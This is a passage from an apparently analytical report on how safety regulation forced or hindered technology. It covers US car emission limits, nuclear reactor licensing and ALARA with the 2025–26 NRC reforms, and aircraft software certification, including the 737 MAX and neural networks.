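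Honda had already met the 1975 limits without a catalyst. A fuel mixture with plenty of air burns cleanly but is hard to ignite, so Honda's CVCC engine ignited fuel in a small extra chamber, from which a jet of flame spread into a leaner mixture in the main cylinder. In *Introducing the CVCC*, Honda recounts that one of these engines passed the EPA's test in December 1972, after 50,000 miles. The engine was fitted in a Nissan because Honda did not yet make a big enough car. By the following April, every Honda the EPA tested had met the 1975 limits easily. However, the EPA thought that other carmakers would need considerably more than five years to convert their factories, so most of the industry still needed another solution.

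The catalytic converters of 1975 passed exhaust gases over small amounts of platinum and similar metals, which helped carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen. Lead from petrol coats the metals and stops the reaction. Carmakers could not fix this themselves, so the EPA required unleaded petrol for cars with converters, under rules that *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates to 1974.

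Nitrogen oxides were harder to control because a catalyst has to remove oxygen from them, while it has to add oxygen to carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A three-way catalyst can do both, but only if the engine burns almost exactly 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. Keeping to that ratio requires an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that continually adjusts the fuel. Most new cars had such systems by 1981.

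### When cars met the limits

The EPA and Congress postponed the final limits three times, until model year 1978. President Ford's White House wanted to keep the 1975–76 limits through model year 1981. In 1976 Senate opponents, with the industry's support, filibustered and killed a bill that included a further extension. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), this left the carmakers facing a shutdown when production of the 1978 models began. They and the car workers' union used that prospect to pressure Congress, which agreed to new limits in August 1977. The table gives the main limits in grams per mile.

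| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Original requirement for 1975 (nitrogen oxides 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Federal limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Federal limit, 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Federal limit, 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Federal limit, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
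| Federal limit, phased in from 1994 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

New cars met the original hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. Congress turned the 0.4-gram limit for nitrogen oxides into a research goal with no legal force. That limit became binding again only with later standards, which took effect from 1994, according to the EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994). A three-way catalyst could meet it by the early 1980s, so technology does not explain the whole delay.

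### How much did the law cause?

In *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, Resources stressed the missed standards, postponed deadlines and court disputes under the whole 1970 Act. Almost thirty years later, the National Research Council credited the car limits with bringing both kinds of catalyst to market. Both accounts can be right, because missed deadlines alone do not show that a law failed.

Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* gives California more of the credit, arguing that catalysts would have developed more slowly if the state had not been willing to push carmakers. California did introduce many controls first, but in 1973 the federal government was stricter on carbon monoxide. The state had proposed a limit of 17 grams per mile for 1975, and Ruckelshaus imposed 9 to make sure carmakers used catalysts.

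The law did not cause the original inventions. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built catalytic converters well before 1970, and Honda began its research on air pollution in 1965, though with foreign regulation in mind. But there had been no market for the technology. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* cites Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, who argued in 1970 that individual buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car and that government therefore had to shape the market.

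Europe offers a rough comparison. Its regulators required new emission controls only after those controls had succeeded in the United States, and the European Community did not in effect require catalysts on all new petrol cars until about 1993. Europe had less reason to hurry, because smog was worse in Los Angeles than in most European cities. Even so, a gap of more than a decade suggests that the American law brought catalysts into use much sooner, at least outside California.

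### Why forcing worked

The target was easy to measure because a laboratory could run a car through a fixed test and weigh what came out of its exhaust. The arguments of 1972 and 1973 were therefore about future cars and whether factories could build enough of them. Catalytic converters already worked in factories, but engineers still had to make them survive heat, vibration and 50,000 miles on the road. The National Research Council limits its definition of technology forcing to technology already shown to be feasible on an experimental or pilot scale.

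Competition helped because Honda and Mazda threatened to sell cleaner cars, and converter suppliers had a financial interest in telling the EPA what their products could do. One supplier, Engelhard, said that Chrysler had refused to buy from it partly because of its 1972 testimony. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit had forbidden carmakers to share emissions research. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the resulting lack of information and how the EPA's hearings and technical assessments produced knowledge for regulators, companies and suppliers.

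The maximum penalty of $10,000 a car was not very credible, because it would have cost the industry $100 billion for a year's production of ten million cars. Chrysler spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as General Motors and Ford. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* reports that the economists Gerard and Lave suggest Chrysler may not have expected the EPA to enforce the law. Chrysler's size may also explain the lower spending, because American Motors, which was smaller still, spent about as much as Chrysler relative to its market share. Smaller penalties were more credible. The EPA ordered Chrysler to recall a class of 1975 cars that exceeded the limits, and the court upheld the order in *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980).

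The option to postpone made the law more credible, because the EPA could excuse a missed deadline without abandoning the limits. The interim limits mattered most, because in 1975 they forced companies to build catalysts in large numbers while the final limits were suspended. By contrast, Congress kept the 0.4-gram figure for nitrogen oxides after 1977 but set no deadline, so carmakers had no legal reason to reach it.

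### California's electric-car mandate

In 1990 California tried to force a larger change by requiring the largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of the cars they offered for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars. The target was measurable and several companies could compete, but batteries were still heavy and expensive and gave cars a short range. In 1996 the state dropped the requirements for 1998 and 2001. It later let companies meet much of the 2003 requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

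The mandate also depended more on buyers than the 1970 limits did. Those limits applied to every new car, so a customer could avoid a catalyst only by keeping an old car or buying a used one. Electric cars had to compete with new petrol cars that cost less and went further.

The mandate failed to meet its first deadline, but its surviving versions helped electric and plug-in hybrid cars reach about a quarter of new car sales in California in 2024. These versions let companies that sold more zero-emission cars than required sell credits to those that sold fewer. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, in early 2013, after selling $68 million of these credits. However, the better batteries came largely from the electronics industry, and federal subsidies helped create demand. California also accepted clean petrol cars as a substitute, and later state rules were meant to spread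 similar technology to all new cars and light trucks, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, an association of emission-control manufacturers.

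## Nuclear power: did safety rules become a ban?

The exhaust limits made carmakers build a better product, but critics of American nuclear regulation say that it nearly ended an industry. President Trump adopted their view in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). According to the order, utilities completed 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order accuses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose licensing system some people would like to copy for AI, of "throttling nuclear power development" to protect Americans from very remote risks.

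The NRC has used two kinds of safety criterion. Its safety goals set fixed numbers for accident risk. Its rule on radiation exposure requires plants to keep reducing doses for as long as that is reasonable, but sets no fixed stopping point.

### A fixed goal

In 1986, seven years after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, the NRC set safety goals that defined "safe enough" by comparing reactors with other dangers. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Accidents then killed about 5 Americans in 10,000 each year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the goals came to a yearly risk of roughly 5 in 10 million for prompt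 death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

Death records couldn't reveal risks that small, so the NRC also set benchmarks for events inside the plant. According to the NRC's history of the goals, in 1990 the commissioners endorsed a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. The staff later added a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate. For a fleet of about 94 reactors, the first benchmark allows roughly one damaged core a century. A stricter guideline of one in a million for any large release was dropped. The staff spent years trying to define "large" and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve.

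No one can show from operating experience that a plant meets the core-damage benchmark. By the 3/n rule, that would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, and the world's reactors have run for only about 20,000. In that time, at least five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The United States had reactors similar in design to Fukushima's, though none similar to Chernobyl's.

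Engineers therefore calculate the risk. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 demands, both will fail once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. They are not independent if a flood can disable both pumps. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the NRC, pointed to two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but in later ones it was only twice as likely.

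In 1990 the NRC concluded that the plants it had sampled did better than the health goals, but that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. No plant had to meet the goals to get a licence, and the goals came too late to explain why orders for new plants had stopped by 1978.

The safety goals gave the industry some protection from new requirements. Before the NRC can require a change to an existing plant that goes beyond what the law calls adequate protection, it must show that the change would increase safety substantially and justify its cost. The staff uses the goals to screen out changes with too little benefit.

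### A duty without a fixed end point

Radiation rules normally limit a nuclear worker to 5 rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose) and a member of the public to 0.1 rem a year from a licensed facility. Even below these limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. This principle follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely harmless. If the model is right, every reduction does some good, and the only reason to stop is the cost of reducing doses further.

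Britain's version is ALARP, and the mining case behind it is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Edwards, a miner, died when an unsupported side of an underground road collapsed, and the board argued that shoring up every road in its mines would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner could leave a risk alone only if it was insignificant compared with the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, so that there was a "gross disproportion" between the two. The board lost because it had not shown this for the road where Edwards died.

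The gross disproportion test favours safety, since a measure may be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. The judges did not say how much more it could cost. HSE's nuclear inspectors have started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

Suppose a plant's core has a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious damage each year. One such accident in ten would expose the surrounding population to a total of 5 million person-rem, the sum of everybody's doses. The expected dose is

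1/20,000 × 1/10 × 5,000,000 = 25 person-rem a year.

A filter that traps 80% of the radiation would avert 20 person-rem a year, or 800 over 40 years. On the linear model, with about 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, this would prevent 0.4 deaths on average. In 1983 the NRC adopted, for trial use, a value of $1,000 per person-rem averted, which makes the filter worth $800,000. If the filter costs $3 million, it costs more than it is worth. An ALARP regulator using the same value would require it with a disproportion factor of 10 but not with a factor of 2. The NRC has since raised its value to about $5,200 per person-rem, which makes the filter worth about $4.2 million, more than it costs.

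The NRC faced a similar choice after Fukushima, and its decision suggests that it was not trying to remove every remote risk. In 2012 its staff recommended filtered vents for about 30 older boiling-water reactors, though they acknowledged that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost. The commissioners ordered stronger vents but never required the filters, which several European countries already had.

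### How rules could act as a ban

Jack Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) describes how a duty like ALARA could make nuclear power permanently uncompetitive. If engineers find a cheaper way to build reactors, the regulator can say that operators can now afford more protection, and it will keep adding requirements until the saving is gone, so nuclear power could never become much cheaper than its rivals, however good the technology.

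A fixed price per person-rem should prevent this, because it caps the cost of each measure no matter how profitable the plant is. But inspectors do not apply that price to every decision. The NRC wrote in July 2026 that parts of its radiation standards allowed too much subjectivity and could be enforced selectively or inconsistently.

Even so, ALARA explains little of a reactor's cost. It mainly concerns routine doses, whereas the thick containment building, duplicate cooling systems and much of the quality paperwork are there to prevent or contain accidents. The NRC estimates that its whole proposed revision of the radiation rules, including the removal of ALARA, would save industry $9.53 million a year. That is tiny compared with the more than $30 billion cost of the two most recently completed reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, though the estimate may miss savings in the design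 of new plants, such as thinner shielding.

In the 1970s, the NRC and its predecessor issued many technical requirements on matters such as earthquakes, fire, cables and welding records. These applied to plants already under construction as well as new ones. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, builders had to redesign and sometimes tear out finished work. A rule that requires moving a cable tray can cost far more during construction than it would have during design, because the contractor may have to move pipes, repeat inspections and pay idle workers.

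Slower growth in demand and higher interest rates also hurt the industry. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until 1973, then by less than half that rate. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974, along with many coal plants. Interest rates rose sharply, and delays made them more damaging. A plant that costs $1 billion before interest, paid in equal annual instalments, would cost about $1.13 billion with interest at 6% over five years. At 12% over ten years, the same plant would cost about $1.75 billion. A safety rule that causes a delay is responsible for part of that increase, but so is the higher interest rate.

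The period after 2000 is a clearer test, because under a de facto ban few companies would apply for licences and fewer would get them. Companies applied for more than twenty reactors in the late 2000s, and the NRC licensed 14 between 2012 and 2018. Only the two at Vogtle entered service. The owners of two more, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and construction of the other ten never began. Cheap natural gas and flat electricity demand had removed most of the reason to build them. Companies could get licences, though the process took years and cost a lot of money, which may have deterred other applicants.

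### What the construction costs show

In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff compared American nuclear plants with coal plants, which faced the same inflation and many of the same labour problems. Between 1971 and 1978, the cost per kilowatt rose by 142% after inflation for nuclear plants and by 68% for coal plants. Komanoff blamed the difference mainly on safety requirements that tightened as the number of reactors grew. If nuclear costs had risen only as fast as coal costs, their increase would have been about half as large. The comparison is rough, and the true share due to nuclear rules could be larger, because coal plants had to add pollution controls that reactors did not need, or smaller, because reactors were also getting bigger and more complicated for commercial reasons.

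*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected overnight costs, which leave out interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. American reactors begun around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Those still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost about $1,800 to $11,000. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. The paper concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

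Two groups of critics replied in the same journal in 2017, one led by Jonathan Koomey and the other by Alexander Gilbert. They objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, which often ruins a nuclear project. Koomey's group also questioned the use of early American plants, some of which manufacturers had sold at a loss, and of Korean figures that outsiders could not audit. These are serious objections to any claim about what reactors cost their owners, but they matter less for the contrast between countries, unless the Korean figures are badly wrong. Some caution about Korea is justified because investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers there had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

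*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of American plants by component. More than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervision of workers. Some of the extra supervision was a response to safety rules, so "soft" costs overlap with regulatory ones. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. On recent projects, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. Later plants of a standard design also tended to cost more than the first, the opposite of what happens in most manufacturing.

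Other countries show how much depends on management. France built more than fifty reactors with one state utility, one main supplier and a few standard designs, and South Korea did something similar. American utilities, many of which had never built a reactor, ordered custom plants from several suppliers. France later had trouble too. Its Flamanville 3 reactor, begun in 2007 under a French regulator, joined the grid at the end of 2024, about twelve years late and at around four times its original budget. At Vogtle, the builders started before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. McDermott (2026) notes in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that countries around the world have adopted ALARA, so the principle alone cannot explain why Korea built cheaply and America did not, although a difference in how strictly regulators applied it still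 could.

On this evidence, safety rules may account for about half of the rise in American construction costs during the 1970s, though the true share could be much higher or lower. Their share of the decline in orders is probably smaller, because falling demand and expensive credit would have stopped many projects even at the old prices. I think they mattered less than gas prices and bad project management in the failure to build after 2000. None of the studies isolates the effect of safety criteria well enough to give a precise percentage. The 1986 goals contributed almost nothing to these problems, and ALARA probably only a little.

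### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and finish rewriting its regulations by 23 November 2026. Congress had already told the agency in the 2024 ADVANCE Act not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

A new licensing rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, was further along because Congress had ordered it in 2019. The NRC finished it in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). It took effect on 29 April and is optional. Older rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a molten-salt design had to request many exemptions. Part 53 lets designers of any reactor use risk analysis to decide which safety features they need. Officials expect it to cut reviews to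 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported. An earlier draft would have required applicants to propose an overall measure of risk and show that they met it, as Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains. In 1990, the NRC had thought this calculation too uncertain to use in licensing.

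The radiation proposal of July 2026 is more contentious. It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that sets specific duties at specific doses. According to the American Institute of Physics, employers would still have to train workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year, for example, but if doses were below the 5-rem limit, they would no longer have to reduce them as far as reasonably achievable. The NRC said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months, and comments closed on 31 August. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for its own facilities.

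NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the agency was not changing the exposure standards for workers and the public, only "removing the ambiguity". The basic limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a cap, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to limits for the public. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) adds that the proposal would raise the dose limits for radioactive effluents. Existing operators could keep their current programmes, and many probably will.

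The executive order says that the linear model lacks a sound scientific basis, which overstates the scientific case for the change. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray of radiation (roughly 100 rem), with no sign that low doses were harmless. At 1 rem that is an increase of about half a percent, too small to matter much to one worker but not obviously zero. Regulators could acknowledge such a risk and still accept it, as the EPA does with air pollutants. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the rule follows the wishes of the White House and of companies that stand to profit, not the evidence.

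By late October, the first major change to reactor rules under the order had become final. It lets applicants rely on test data from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorised. The NRC also set a target of about a year for most contested hearings, and six months for the simplest. In November it narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new or especially important issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In July the NRC had proposed a much larger, 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing.

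Many of these changes are easy to defend individually, since slow hearings do not make reactors safer. Critics worry more about the combination of tight deadlines, fewer outside reviews and a president who dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which also wants faster licensing, warned that the reforms must not undermine public confidence in the agency's independence. That confidence would be hard to regain after another accident.

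Faster licensing will also help less than its supporters hope if construction is the main problem. TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is an early test. The company applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and by December 2025 the NRC's staff had submitted its case for granting one. That is quick by the agency's past standards, but construction could still be slow, as it was at Vogtle, which took eleven years to build after it was licensed.

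## Aircraft: a one-in-a-billion limit that software cannot be shown to meet

For decades, aircraft regulators have relied on the kind of risk calculation that the NRC thought too uncertain for licensing reactors. In the United States, manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and cannot result from a single failure. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guide to complying with the rule, defines an "extremely improbable" condition as one that is not expected to occur in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually read this as a probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. Europe has essentially the same rule.

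### Where the number came from

The limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They decided that Concorde should do no worse, which allowed it one severe accident caused by system faults per ten million hours. Because checking the combined rate of all possible failures would have been very laborious, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, one in a billion per hour. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982.

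The limit was a comparative standard based on the accident record of the time, and the fleet has since grown too large for it. John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) shows that the figure suits a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about ten million hours, so 100 failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would cause about one catastrophe. A type with 1,000 aircraft would have about ten, too many to call "extremely improbable". The FAA says that the number is not a target for accident rates, and that it has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. A calculated probability below the limit is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

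### How engineers calculate a rate they cannot observe

Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control channels, either of which can control it alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

a tenth of the limit. Engineers can measure how often one channel fails, because a fleet of 100 aircraft flies 300,000 hours in a year. They never have to observe a double failure.

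The risk is higher if a failure can go unnoticed. Suppose the second channel is a standby that mechanics check every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, there is a 1% chance that the standby has already failed, so the risk of losing both channels in the next hour is one in ten million, a hundred times the limit. Checking every ten hours would reduce that risk to one in a billion.

As with a reactor's backup pumps, the multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. If one channel failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the other channel, the aircraft loses both once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. The FAA treats failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however rare.

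This method does not protect against software mistakes if both channels run the same program, because an input that triggers a mistake in one will trigger it in the other.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Testing the whole program instead would take too long. By the 3/n rule, showing that it meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one test system. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and every change to the software would cast doubt on the earlier results.

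In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined possible shortcuts and rejected them in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini did the same that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

Developers can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The rest take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

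Different teams could also write separate versions of a program and have the computers vote on each output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found that multiple versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so teams working separately can still make mistakes on the same ones.

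An example from Butler and Finelli shows how much the system's reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs them every second. If they fail independently, two wrong versions will outvote the correct one about once in 100 million hours. If they always fail on the same inputs, the system will fail about every 280 hours, as often as a single version would.

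Testing can miss the difference between versions that fail independently and versions that tend to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

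Faster computers have since changed part of this argument. If 10,000 computers each simulated flights at 1,000 times normal speed, they would complete three billion hours in less than two weeks. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that more testing makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment reliably detects wrong answers. The simulator would also have to reproduce the rare situations in which the software fails, and the simulator's designers may not have thought of them.

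### Assurance levels instead of failure rates

DO-178A, the 1985 edition of the industry's guidelines for aircraft software, set no limit on software error rates because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. DO-178B (1992) and the current DO-178C (2011) set no limit either. They assign software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, and list objectives for each level. Hardware failures still have to meet the numerical limits, while software is subject to a process standard. The table shows how the two fit together, with the counts of objectives from Rushby (2017).

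| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

The objectives cover plans, requirements, reviews, tests and control of changes. At the higher levels, developers have to trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. At Level A, people independent of the developers must verify more than 40% of the objectives.

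Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program deploys the engines' thrust reversers only if the pilot has selected them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying weight. One test can run that line of code, but showing the effect of each of the three conditions takes at least four. Developers derive the tests from the requirements and then check how much of the code the tests have run, so the method can also expose code that no requirement calls for.

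The FAA takes a similar approach to evacuation slides and emergency lighting. It exempts them from the probability rule and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests, because it could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show compliance.

Rushby (2006), in *Scientific Certification*, summed up the reasoning behind such standards: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". Littlewood and Strigini were harsher, arguing that regulators demanded a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it had been achieved, accepted an insufficient substitute.

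### Does the process produce the reliability?

Aircraft software has a good safety record. In 2011, Rushby knew of no crash in passenger service that investigators had attributed to a software error, and software-based warnings had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground. But software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours. Rushby thought recent software might actually fail once every ten million hours, or more often.

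Rushby also suggests a way to connect a process to a failure rate. Software without any dangerous flaw never fails dangerously, so

chance of failure ≤ chance of a flaw × chance that flawed software fails.

DO-178B gives credit only for reducing the first factor. Nuclear regulators have typically assumed that the software is flawed and used random tests to limit the second factor to about one in 1,000. Aircraft software is also tested extensively, though developers get no formal credit for it. If that testing also limits the second factor to one in 1,000, a failure rate of one in ten million would imply that about one Level A program in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw. These figures are illustrative guesses, but they suggest that the DO-178B process may contribute less to safety than the one-in-a-billion limit implies.

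There is little direct evidence about the individual objectives. Andy German reported on automated checks of avionics code and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Levels A and B. This is less surprising given that the two levels have nearly the same objectives. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C. The committee that wrote the standard had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and there was even less agreement on why each belonged at a particular level.

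A company's past success does not show that its next product will meet the limit either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone with no other information should still give the next product a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Rushby thinks aviation's good record may owe much to experienced companies, thorough accident investigations and the slow pace at which aircraft designs change. A new industry that copied DO-178C would not automatically get these advantages.

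### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby noted that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. DO-178C is mostly designed to ensure that a program meets its requirements, so it offers less protection when the requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed how serious this weakness can be.

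An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time. In both accidents the sensor gave false readings, and the software responded as Boeing had specified. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. But the false readings also set off several other warnings, and the crews did not respond as expected. If Boeing had classified an unintended activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

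The probability rule gave little protection against this mistake. The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate how often pilots will make errors. If pilots should be able to recognise a warning and respond without excessive workload, a manufacturer may assume that they will do so successfully. A safety analysis can therefore estimate the probability of hardware failures down to one in a billion while in effect assuming that pilots never fail. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guide incorporates that instruction.

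### Limits on how much credit software can get

Some other industries limit how reliable a safety analysis may assume software to be. A 1991 draft guide for British nuclear inspectors said that safety-critical software should never be assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which are occasions when the software must act, for example to shut down the reactor. Testers could support this figure by running 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, a large but feasible number.

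The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. Under the cap, software could provide only part of that reliability, so designers would need a second protection system that failed independently of the first and no more than once in 1,000 demands. The cap does not necessarily limit the overall reliability that designers ask for. By 2011, the protection system for a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands.

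IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that use programmable electronics. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, says it generally covers everything except avionics and medical equipment. Under the standard, the claimed failure rate of a single safety system that acts only on demand cannot be lower than one in 100,000 demands. For a system that operates continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the same figure as for aircraft and just as impossible to confirm by testing. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what following its recommended practices proved about reliability. They also denied having proposed a universal limit, since safety software ranges from a few lines of code to air traffic control.

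A cap suits a reactor better than an aircraft. A reactor's protection system usually only has to shut the reactor down, and a simple second system can do the same. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so any backup system must also be able to fly the plane.

### Neural networks

A neural network fits DO-178C badly, even if it does its job well. Suppose a manufacturer wants to use one to find the runway in camera images. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a line that compares airspeed with a limit to the requirement behind it. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, which a training program adjusted to fit example images. No requirement explains why one weight is 0.31 and not 0.29. The coverage tests also reveal little, because the code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few images may exercise all of it.

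The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by applying much of the old discipline to the data. It published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and expanded it in 2024 to cover systems that work in a team with people as well as those that only assist them. The manufacturer has to define the network's operating conditions, such as the weather, lighting and types of runway, and show that the training and test data represent them. The manufacturer also has to estimate how well the network will perform on images it has not seen, test it with disturbed inputs, and check that it still behaves as intended on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025 EASA turned this work into a formal regulatory proposal, with comments due by February 2026.

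The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. It follows a similar sequence, from requirements for the data to checks on the installed model, and initially focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service.

Neither method removes the statistical problem. Even 30,000 varied test approaches without an error would support a limit no stricter than one error in 10,000, and thousands of frames from one video of a sunny landing would be much weaker evidence.

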